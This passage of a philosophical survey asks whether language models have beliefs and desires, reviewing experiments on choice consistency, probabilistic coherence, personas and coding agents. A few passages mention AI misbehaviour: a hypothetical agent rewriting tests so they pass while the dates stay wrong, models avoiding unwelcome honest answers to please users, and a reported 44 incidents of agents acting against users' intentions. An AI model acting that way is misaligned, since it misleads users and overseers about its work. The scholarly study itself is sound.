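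Bolker's proof also requires far more propositions than any language has sentences to express, and Rabinowicz thinks Davidson's project fails as it stands for this reason. He allows that an approximate version might work for a language with enough sentences, but Davidson never showed that it would.

Davidson did not require people to meet all these demands perfectly in order to have beliefs. By that standard, nobody would have any. He reports that people's choices in experiments are seldom perfectly consistent, but rarely depart absurdly from the theory. An interpreter has to find the subject more or less coherent, and has several options when some choices do not fit.

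An interpreter can explain choices that seem inconsistent by describing the options differently. A subject who accepts a bet when the gains are listed first but refuses it when the losses are may not regard these as the same bet. This can be a good explanation, but if the interpreter gives it for every inconsistency, no choice could ever count against her account of the subject's beliefs and desires. She should accept a new description only if it helps to predict other choices.

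Another possibility is that the subject has changed his mind. This is hard to rule out with a person, but she can rule it out with a language model by restarting it before each question. Sampling may still make the model choose differently from one run to the next. She could count a choice made 95 times out of 100 as a clear preference and one made 52 times as near indifference, but Jeffrey's theory does not specify a cutoff. Researchers have measured how consistently models choose, so she can use their results to estimate how often she will face this problem.

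The interpreter can also make weaker claims. A subject might have stable preferences about money but none about works of art, or his choices might establish only that his credence lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Or she can attribute to him the coherent set of preferences that fits most of his choices and count the others as mistakes, though she may not be able to tell from choices alone whether someone has reasoned badly or wants something unusual. If none of these approaches makes sense of what he does, an interpretationist would conclude that he has no definite preferences about these matters.

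## Experiments on whether language models choose consistently

Suppose a model chooses to receive a kayak rather than a parrot, and in a later run it chooses the parrot. If the prompts were identical, the difference came from sampling. If the experimenter listed the parrot first the second time, the model was responding to something irrelevant. If she added that the nearest lake is a day's drive away, the new choice was sensible.

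An interpreter can average out sampling noise by asking the same question many times. If a model chooses differently in different situations, she can treat those choices as separate preferences, each about its own situation. Sensitivity to irrelevant wording is a more serious problem, because the preference she measures then depends partly on how she phrased the question.

### Choosing between 500 outcomes

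Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a list of 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The prompt described two outcomes, and the model had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers put the questions in both orders and pooled the answers to estimate how likely the model was to choose each outcome. They then looked for a single scale of value that would reproduce these choices. On this scale, each outcome x has an average value μx and a variance σx², and

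> P(model chooses x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time.

The scale fitted the choices of more capable models better. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, were rarer in models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each pair.

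Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries. The value of a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should lie halfway between the values of $100 and nothing, and the more capable models came closer to this. Other prompts left out the probabilities. The value of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average value of wins by the individual candidates, weighted by how likely each was. This comes close to testing Jeffrey's formula, because "a Democrat wins" in effect joins the individual candidates' wins with "or". But an interpreter doesn't know the model's credences about the candidates in advance, and any value between those of the best and worst candidates would fit some set of credences.

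To check for sensitivity to wording, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question and relabelled the options. The values they obtained for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes, and also when the question followed a long, unrelated programming task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found similar results when they repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted scales predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back from the fitting.

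Pooling the two orders hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answered "A" would choose every outcome exactly half the time, and the analysis would count it as indifferent between all of them.

### Changing the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied whether the options ran from "Very important" to "Not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model replied with a number or with the words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set the temperature to 0, so sampling can explain little of this variation.

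Shifts this large would invalidate a comparison between a model and a national culture, but they don't show that people would answer more consistently. People also answer surveys differently when the options change order, and the figure of 0.114 measures how much countries differ, not how much people's answers shift.

In another experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. Ratings changed when the models had to give reasons first, and when the prompt described them as job applicants or careers advisers instead of hiring managers. Khan and colleagues count all these changes as instability, but some may be reasonable. Giving reasons can correct a hasty judgment, and a hiring manager and an applicant might well look for different things in a letter. The result with the reversed answer scale is better evidence of instability because nothing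 relevant changed.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues revisited this claim by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

They conclude that the forced choice had largely created the preference. But GPT-4o might also have learned in training that "No preference" is the proper answer to questions about human lives. An interpreter could test between these explanations by keeping the neutral option and offering two lives in one country against one in another. A model that values all lives equally should choose the two, wherever they are. If GPT-4o really valued one life in Japan as much as ten in the United States, it would save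 one person in Japan rather than two in the United States.

### Improving one of the options

Fitting a scale of value to a fixed list of choices is easier than predicting new ones, so Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tried a harder test. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and produced seven versions of each, from worst to best. After checks by people and another model, they kept 100 of these "ladders". They had models choose between each version and each of the same 30 statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if it never chose the outcome less often as the outcome improved.

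Averaged over 16 model configurations, the pass rate was only 59.5%. Letting a model reason before answering usually helped:

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

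GPT-5.4 mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, so this test does not support the claim that consistency simply rises with capability. The models usually recognised the improvements, picking the better version 97.3% of the time when they chose directly between two versions of the same outcome. They were inconsistent when they compared those versions with something else.

The test is strict, because a model fails if it chooses an outcome ten times out of 20 and its improved version nine times, even if its choices otherwise rise steadily. Most of the failures seem to be small dips like this, since a curve that never falls fitted the results closely on average. A flat curve also counts as a pass, and Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate partly because its choices hardly changed as the outcomes improved. The dips probably come from wording, since there should be little sampling noise at a temperature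 of 0. Each improved version changes the wording as well as the outcome, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

Results also varied by subject. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. An interpreter may therefore find a clear ranking on one topic and very little on another.

### Choosing tasks and investments

In all the experiments above, the model chose between descriptions, and its choice had no consequences. But in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Some trials offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Others offered a choice between two questions to answer, or between two pieces of professional work to do.

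Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, like converting temperatures, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This looks like a reasonable response to context, since only the kind of work differed at any given length. The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking.

More capable models produced fewer cycles when choosing between questions (correlation −0.67). Some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second, which produces cycles by itself. Without the models that had strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and a statistically insignificant −0.25 for professional work. Wang and colleagues reply that cyclic choices are incoherent whether position bias or conflicting values caused them. They are right about the choices, but an interpreter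 who can measure the bias can also correct for it and examine the pattern that remains.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for 12 models choosing between investments. A typical choice was between an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and one of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning. When the two investments were identical, most models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, nearly always picked the same label.

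After Buchanan and Foster corrected for position, the choices were very orderly. When one investment was better than the other in both respects, every model preferred it. Claude 4.5 Haiku's choices were transitive in 86% of the relevant triples, and every other model's were in at least 95%. All 12 models were risk-averse, some much more than others.

Adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the original two changed how strongly the models favoured one of those two over the other, although it should have made no difference. Their order of preference stayed the same. An interpreter who judges how strong a preference is by how often the model makes the choice would therefore do better to rely on the order alone, which is all that Bolker's theorem requires.

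### One ranking or several

The newest test of transitivity suggests that averaging a model's choices can hide systematic patterns as well as noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models, with up to 35 billion parameters, which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They used four wordings and presented the options in both orders. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

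To see whether noise could explain such results, Chawla and colleagues used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Choices based on a single ranking always satisfy this condition if every item has the same kind of random noise. The models violated it, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

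This is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues than it seems, because their scale allows some outcomes to have noisier values than others. Suppose a model's values for x and y are steady but its value for z varies a lot. It might almost always choose x over y, yet choose either of them over z only slightly more than half the time. That violates the condition even though the model has a single underlying ranking. But unequal noise can't explain a genuine cycle like the one with the athlete.

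Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings, each consistent, and that sampling selects one of them. The idea comes from voting theory. If a model used the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. In many cases, several rankings predicted held-back choices better than a single ranking did. The improvement was largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

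The number of rankings varied widely. One was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, the cities and the isotopes, but the jokes required about three. DeepSeek-R1 14B required several even for city populations, with Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Population is a matter of fact rather than values, so the extra rankings here probably reflect confusion. The statistics also can't distinguish several rankings from noise that affects many items together.

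If the rankings are real, the interpreter should not average over them, because there may be nothing that holds the average preference. Whether the rankings belong to one chooser or several is a question about who holds the beliefs. Chawla and colleagues' result deserves the most weight on whether the variation between repeated answers is just noise around one preference. But their models are much smaller than the best ones, and a newer model, Gemma 4, is far more uniform.

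### Probabilities that fit together

Beliefs can be inconsistent too. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of snow, an 80% chance that the train will be late if it snows, and a 10% chance that it will be late otherwise. It should then give a 31% chance that the train will be late, because

> 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

This is an instance of the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether seven frontier models obey the law, and finds that they differ about 4.5-fold in coherence. Lasting violations occurred on particular questions, did not depend on how long a model reasoned, and were a sign that its answer was wrong. So an interpreter can't remove them by asking again and averaging. She might reasonably say that the model has no settled credence about those questions.

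Credences should also be consistent over time. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, whatever she learns, should be more confident already. Her present credence should equal the average of her expected future credences, a property known as being a martingale. Fabian Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violated this requirement in simple statistical experiments, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) starts from this result.

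More recent results depend heavily on the model and its tools. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave evidence over many turns to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models used the evidence better, but only occasionally matched the correct Bayesian answer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models in strategic games update in a roughly Bayesian way, but get worse at it as the game goes on. The newest of these studies, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), finds that models do drastically better when they can reason and run code, and can then approximate even answers that have no exact formula. An interpretationist has no reason to discount these results because the models used tools, just as she wouldn't ignore an accountant's conclusions because he used a spreadsheet.

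*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether stated probabilities also guide what a model does. It treats a belief as one hidden number and tries to use that number to reconstruct a model's answers to 16 prompts for various statements and decisions. For the most capable models, the reconstruction scored above 0.90 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. These models' stated probabilities were also fairly good measurements of the hidden number. This is close to what an interpreter hopes for, since a single belief explains many kinds of behaviour.

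### Inferring costs from diagnoses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to Davidson's method of inferring beliefs and desires together. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, they described patients to four models and asked how likely each patient was to have a certain condition. In separate conversations, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision. They then calculated which preferences among the possible outcomes would best explain the decisions.

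Suppose a false alarm has a penalty of 1, a missed illness has a penalty of 4, and deferring has a penalty of 0.5. For a patient with a 30% chance of being ill, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing illness and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out, so deferring is best. At 10%, the expected penalty for ruling it out is only 0.4, so that becomes the best choice. Yamin and colleagues worked in the other direction, inferring the penalties from probabilities and choices.

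The share of decisions that the inferred costs and stated probabilities accounted for ranged from 61% for Llama 4 Scout to 82% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. When the researchers put each model's earlier probability into the prompt, the share rose to between 85% and 100%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning reached 100%.

That improvement also creates a difficulty, because supplying the number makes the models easier to interpret partly by changing the preferences we attribute to them. The models deferred less when they saw a number, so the costs that explained their decisions changed too. An agent that already had a credence of 30% would learn nothing from reading that the chance is 30%. So either the models had not been using the stated probability in their original decisions, or the mention of a probability made them treat the task differently.

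*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) had already tested models' stated probabilities without assuming anything about how bad each kind of error would be. If a model gives a group of patients the same 30% chance of illness, but those it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its diagnoses used information that its stated probability left out. The paper found such discrepancies, but they were small in the strongest models.

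### How consistent are people?

People fail many of these tests. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but named a higher selling price for the riskier one. Economists call this a *preference reversal*. It is a more basic failure than a dip on one of Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, because choosing and pricing are two standard ways of measuring the same preference. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that most people choose to save some lives for certain rather than gamble when a question describes the outcomes as lives saved, but choose the gamble when it describes the same outcomes as deaths.

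The probabilities people assign are also inconsistent in regular ways. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that when exactly one of three or more possibilities must happen, the probabilities people give them add up to more than 1, and that listing the ways something could happen makes it seem more likely.

Position affects people's choices too. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings, and 40% preferred the pair on the far right, well above the 25% expected by chance. Some models have a much stronger bias, picking the same label almost every time when offered two identical investments. Averaging over both orders is therefore more important for models than for people.

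Few experiments compare people and models directly. In the best known, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play classic games about trust, fairness, risk and cooperation, and compared its play with that of tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. GPT-4's behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of a randomly chosen person, and where it differed from the average it tended to be more generous. Its choices were consistent with maximising the average of its own payoff and its partner's. It also changed its play with experience and when the researchers framed the same game differently.

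A model could resemble a random person even if it drew a new personality at random for every game, so the resemblance is not evidence of consistency. The finding that a single goal fitted several games is better evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation, and regard evidence from games as suggestive but not decisive.

Chawla and colleagues' human data are hard to compare with the model results. People's answers to the car dilemmas also split into several rankings. The main one, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored people of high status. But these answers came from many people, so the split may reflect disagreement between them rather than inconsistency within any one person. A fair comparison would require asking one person the same questions hundreds of times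 without her remembering her earlier answers, which is possible only with a model.

### How much an interpreter can compute

By human standards, the best models choose consistently enough for an interpreter to attribute many preferences to them. Their choices should form few cycles when the options differ clearly, and presenting the options in both orders can remove much of the position bias. When the options are close in value, or concern topics like personal freedom, the results may depend on the wording.

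Davidson's method requires those small differences to be measured precisely. If each desirability in the ferry example could be wrong by 0.5 in either direction, the speaker's credence of 0.25 could be anywhere from 0.125 to 0.375. This uncertainty adds to the range that Bolker's theorem already allows. None of these experiments recovered a model's credences from its preferences alone, and their results give little reason to expect that trying to do so would produce precise values.

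Yamin and colleagues' approach is more practical. The interpreter asks the model for probabilities in English, checks them against its decisions, and uses them to estimate its desires. She is no longer a radical interpreter, because she assumes from the start that the model's words have their usual meanings. But her estimate is usable, provided that she does not show the model its probabilities before it decides.

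## Evidence from conversations and working agents: who holds the beliefs

Suppose a customer asks a shop's help desk on Monday whether it repairs kettles, and "Robin" says yes. On Thursday she asks again, and "Robin" says the shop has never repaired kettles. If Robin is one person, he is confused or dishonest, but if several employees sign as "Robin", one of them may just be new. The customer can't tell how inconsistent anyone is until she knows who wrote each message.

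An interpreter of language models is in a similar position. Choice experiments have found that a model's answers can change with the wording of a question, and that several rankings sometimes fit its choices better than one. This counts against belief only if all the answers came from the same subject. That subject might be the trained model, meaning the network with its fixed weights. But it might also be the *persona*, which is the character a model presents in a conversation, such as a named assistant. Or it might be the single conversation, or a language agent that stores notes between tasks. An interpreter should expect different results depending on which of them has the beliefs:

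| Subject | Answers should agree | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | In all conversations | Two conversations with the same model accept different things |
| Persona | Wherever the character appears, even on another model | The same character gives different opinions in two conversations |
| Conversation | On every copy restarted from the same point | The copies disagree, or one reply contradicts itself |
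| Agent with memory | In all tasks that use the same notes | The agent ignores its notes, or acts the same without them |

### Models, machines and conversations

Some beliefs are better attributed to individual conversations than to the trained model, though the model is the obvious candidate because it is what companies release and researchers test. Suppose a user mentions in one conversation that her office has moved from York to Leeds. In another conversation, running on the same weights at the same time, she has given only the old address. An interpreter who attributes everything to the model has to say that it believes the office is in both cities. The interpreter can instead say that the model is disposed to believe what users tell it about their offices, and that each conversation has its own belief about the address.

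Some beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, appear in nearly every conversation because of the model's weights. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the weights store *dispositional* representations, like the things a person knows while thinking about something else. The network's activity in response to a prompt would then contain the *occurrent* representations, which are in use at the time.

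Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, rejects the abstract model as the holder of the beliefs because abstract objects can't cause anything. He assumes the holder is a copy of the model running on a server, though he allows there may be a case for counting each chat session as a separate agent. Servers don't correspond one-to-one with conversations. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, quoted in *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI*, points out that whatever produces one user's AI "friend" may be producing millions of other characters at the same time.

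The philosopher David Chalmers considers four candidates for what we talk to when we talk to a language model: the model, the hardware, "virtual instances" of the model and conversation threads. According to the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, we talk to virtual entities, each belonging to the memory thread of one conversation. Chalmers compares them to characters in the television series *Severance*, whose employer has separated their memories of work from their memories of home. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks that asking where the thing we talk to is physically located leads to a dead end. For an interpreter, though, the choice between these candidates determines which answers should agree with one another.

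It is reasonable to treat a conversation thread as a real thing with effects of its own, though it may seem too insubstantial to believe anything. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which runs on many machines around the world and is still a real cart. The post also contrasts a chatbot with Frodo, who can move a reader but can't respond to what she says. Whether a thread has beliefs depends on how it behaves. A shopping cart is real but does nothing that would justify attributing beliefs to it.

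### A new agent for every session

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. One of their replies, which is close to Chalmers's view, is that each session may produce a new agent. The agent playing chess with you today may want to beat you and have no interest in poetry, even though yesterday's session wrote you a sonnet. Both tasks are difficult, and goals and plans explain well how the model manages them within each session.

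An interpreter who could count a new agent whenever an answer changed would never find a contradiction. Treating each thread as a single agent limits this freedom. A model keeps no trace of other conversations unless software supplies it, which is a reason, independent of any change in its answers, to count separate conversations as separate agents. No similar reason exists for counting a new agent halfway through a reply.

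Separating sessions does not remove all the instability, because a model can contradict itself within one reply. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel reports that he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and said that iron has atomic number 27. Then, in the same reply, it listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

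An interpreter could also restart a conversation, such as Marion Starlight's, many times from the same point to see whether it had a settled view. If the copies split evenly between answers, it had no settled view, even if each copy goes on to defend its own answer.

The new-agent reply is least convincing as a response to the effects of wording. When an experimenter lists the same two options in the opposite order, she starts a different conversation, so strictly speaking there are two agents and neither has contradicted itself. But the second agent has no relevant information that the first lacked, and the reply doesn't explain why such a trivial change should produce an agent with different preferences.

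### Role play

A user can ask an assistant to play a doctor in 1840 who blames cholera on bad air. A few messages later, out of character, the assistant may say that contaminated water spreads it. We wouldn't normally call this a contradiction, just as we wouldn't say an actor contradicts himself when his lines conflict with what he says offstage. Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), apply this comparison to chatbots in general and treat even the helpful assistant as a role.

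Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to someone playing twenty questions without having chosen an object. Suppose the answers so far leave two possibilities, a piano with 60% probability and a drum with 40%. If an experimenter restarts the game from this point a hundred times and asks whether the object has keys, she should get about 60 yeses and 40 noes. A person who had chosen the piano would say yes every time. Each run of the model's game may be consistent, but before the question there was no fact about which object it had in mind. Shanahan and colleagues think that a chatbot keeps a range of possible characters open, which they call a *superposition*, and that the conversation gradually narrows the range. They don't mean that the network contains an explicit representation of each character.

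Models that reason in writing before they reply can avoid this problem. If the model writes "piano" in its notes and the software keeps the notes in the context, the conversation contains a commitment to the piano. Nearly all the restarted games should then end with a piano, even though the network still chooses tokens by probability.

Role play may be an alternative to belief or a way of having beliefs. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) distinguishes three positions. If models are "mindless machines", it is false and inappropriate to say that they believe things. If they are "mere roleplayers", saying so is false but useful, as it is when we attribute beliefs to a film's characters to follow the plot. This is close to Mallory's view that users are playing make-believe. If models are "minimal cognitive agents", some of what we say about their beliefs and desires is literally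 true.

People often defend the first position by saying that a model only predicts tokens or multiplies matrices, which leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. Shevlin replies with an idea from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that one system can have several correct descriptions at different levels. For example, the same process can be described as nerve cells firing in the skin, as the nervous system comparing signals from warm and cold sensors, and as a person monitoring whether she is too hot. This reply removes an objection to attributing beliefs to models, but it leaves open how well such attributions work.

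Shevlin objects to the second position on the grounds that role play normally needs an actor. A character sounds angry because the actor intends to portray anger. If nothing behind the chatbot has intentions, it is puzzling that we can predict its behaviour so well by attributing intentions to it. One answer is that a model assembles new characters from pieces of the many coherent characters in human writing. Shevlin compares this to *exquisite corpse*, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only part of it. He thinks the comparison suits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but not assistants that keep a steady character while they search the web, examine images and work with other agents.

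The cholera scene suggests a way to test for something behind the character. Halfway through the scene, the user writes that her own son really is ill. If the model stops playing the doctor and tells her to get medical help and give the boy fluids, an interpreter who had attributed beliefs only to the doctor would not have predicted it. To predict it, the interpreter needs a subject that knew the facts all along and could tell when the role play had stopped. Someone who thinks there is only role play could say that one character has replaced another, but would still have to explain why this happened at exactly the right moment.

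In other cases, role play is the better explanation. Anthropic had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. As Shevlin notes, such claims are unconnected to anything the system could do. Assuming that Claudius believed it had a body would therefore help predict little except similar remarks. An interpreter would do better to look for beliefs about stock and prices, which should affect what Claudius orders and charges.

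### One goal behind every conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein also reply that the behaviour may not be unstable. A single goal, such as pleasing the user, could produce different answers for different people. A model that praises a tax cut to one user and criticises it to another may have the same belief about it both times. In that case, they argue, the changing answers would be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs.

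If the model wants to please the user, its answers should depend only on signs of what she would like to hear. The new-agent reply does not predict this. An experimenter could test the prediction by mentioning the user's political party in one conversation and her shoe size in another. Pleasing the user probably explains some of the variation, but it can't explain why many models choose whichever of two identical investments comes first, since that choice pleases the user no more than the other would.

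Frankish proposes a different goal. He first asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether the novelist Balzac married, where he married, whether he was in Rome that day, where his bride was, and where an admirer called Sally should go to visit the town where he married. The belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, predicts the gist of every answer. In another trial the chatbot said he married in Paris, which is a further reason to attribute some beliefs to conversations rather than to the model.

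Desires are harder to attribute than beliefs. Dennett's method gives a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People inform and warn one another because they depend on cooperation, but Frankish argues that a chatbot has no needs that communication could satisfy. He therefore credits it with one desire, to play what he calls the *chat game*. The player receives text from an unknown source and must give informative, truthful, relevant and clear replies. Users can change the rules for a session, for instance by asking for fiction or verse. Just as a chess computer can want to play chess without wanting company or excitement, a chatbot can play the chat game without wanting to tell anyone anything. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and hardly any desires.

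He also considers the goal of predicting the next word. An interpreter could get predictions from this goal only by attributing to the system detailed beliefs about which words follow which in each context, and then she might as well go back to studying how the system works.

The chat game and the goal of pleasing the user lead to different predictions when the truth is unwelcome. If a user shares a bad poem, a chatbot playing the chat game would find something honest to say, while one that wanted to please the user would praise the poem. Models tend to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, which fits the goal of pleasing the user better, though this avoidance could also be tact.

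The claim that models want only to play the chat game is hard to refute because users can change the game's rules, so almost any reply could count as a legitimate move. Most of the predictions then come from the user's instructions and few from the desire to play. Frankish credits people with more desires than this because their speech is connected with a great deal of other behaviour. The same is now true of models that edit files and run programs. If a model keeps changing a program until it works, we can predict its next step from a desire for a working program, but not from a desire to chat.

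### Quasi-belief and belief*

Some philosophers want to use the interpreter's evidence without claiming that models really believe anything. Chalmers says that a system *quasi-believes* something if its behaviour is interpretable, in an appropriate way, as believing it. He uses this condition, which interpretationists offer as a theory of belief, only to define a new term. A programmer can then ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing for Linux or for Windows, which affects the code it will produce, without first settling the philosophical debate about belief. Some object that models are too erratic even for quasi-beliefs. Chalmers replies that a core of consistency is enough, and that a model lacks quasi-beliefs about topics on which it is too inconsistent.

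Schwitzgebel's term is *belief\**, pronounced, if anyone bothers, with the asterisk. He is more specific about what a language model has to do. To believe\* that Paris is the capital of France, it must:

- say so consistently when someone asks
- often bring it in when it bears on another question
- rarely deny it or claim not to know
- draw obvious conclusions from it when they matter
- keep doing these things unless it meets evidence to the contrary.

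Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 did very well on common knowledge. But when he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes declined to answer. He holds that attributing a belief to a model needs only to be good enough for the purpose at hand, and he recommends no sharp boundary between models that have beliefs and models that don't. He also expected the technology to change quickly.

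Schwitzgebel's example of a nursing robot is closer to ordinary belief. Someone moves a patient's pills while the robot is away. The robot returns to the old drawer, finds it empty, asks whether anyone has moved the pills, and starts to search. The belief\* that the pills were in the drawer explains this behaviour. For Schwitzgebel, however, genuine belief also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised. A robot that behaved the right way but had no experiences would be at best an in-between case. He suspects that people will drop the asterisk anyway, and that the meaning of "belief" will change.

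Both terms let people with different theories of mind collect the same evidence and agree on what a system is likely to do. A strict interpretationist doesn't need them, because on that view anything that meets the conditions already has beliefs. Congdon objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. Some questions do require that decision, such as whether a chatbot that misleads someone has lied, but a programmer who wants to know what code the model will write doesn't need to make it.

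Neither term specifies who has the quasi-belief. If Schwitzgebel's answers about waffles came from separate conversations, each conversation might have had a firm quasi-belief about them.

### Agents at work

In an ordinary chat, the interpreter has little evidence except the model's assertions. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the objection that producing text is too limited a form of action to reveal desires. They reply that we would readily attribute beliefs and desires to a person whose whole life took place in text, and that much human action already takes place that way. The objection doesn't apply to models that control robots, such as Gemini Robotics.

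Coding agents provide more evidence because they work towards one objective through many steps, and a longer task gives a mistaken interpretation more chances to fail. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the dates on a booking site. The agent suspects the time zone setting, changes it and runs the tests, but two still fail. It then reads the database code, discovers that the program confuses days with months, undoes its first change and fixes that instead. The belief that the time zone setting was wrong explains the first edit, and the failed tests explain why the agent gave up that belief. The desire for correct dates explains why it took all these steps.

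The interpreter can also put obstacles in the agent's way. If she removes its usual search tool and it finds the code another way, she can predict its behavior better by attributing a desire to it than by listing its habits. She can also find out more exactly what it wants. If an agent rewrites the tests so that they pass while the site still shows the wrong dates, it wanted passing tests more than correct dates.

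### Borrowed goals, short memories and shallow values

One of the three complications Goldstein and Levinstein mention is that the user sets an agent's goals, so any desires we attribute to it depend on explicit instructions. But people often acquire desires from instructions too. A taxi driver wants to get to the station because a passenger asked her to, and this desire explains her route as well as any other would. Interpretationism doesn't require a desire to originate with the person who has it.

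Agents' goals also sometimes differ from their users' goals. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report on agents that AI companies use internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An interpreter who inferred each agent's goals only from its instructions would have been wrong in all 44 incidents.

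Agents that keep no notes start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they never build up a lasting set of beliefs. But Shevlin points out that where a system has memory, what it learns can last across a user's account instead of a single conversation. Whether stored notes amount to lasting beliefs depends on how the agent uses them. If it writes on Monday that a supplier has closed, avoids that supplier on Thursday without a reminder, and corrects the note when the supplier reopens, the note functions much as a belief does in a person. In that case the best candidate for the believer is the agent together with its notes, rather than any one conversation.

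Even if an agent keeps no notes, its short memory is a weak reason to deny that it has beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that anyone who has a belief must be able to change it in response to strong evidence, which seems to exclude a network whose weights are fixed. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can change its mind within a session, as the agent did about the time zone, and that people also forget many of their beliefs. At most, Helton's argument would show that the fixed weights contain no beliefs. The activity that changes during a session could still contain them.

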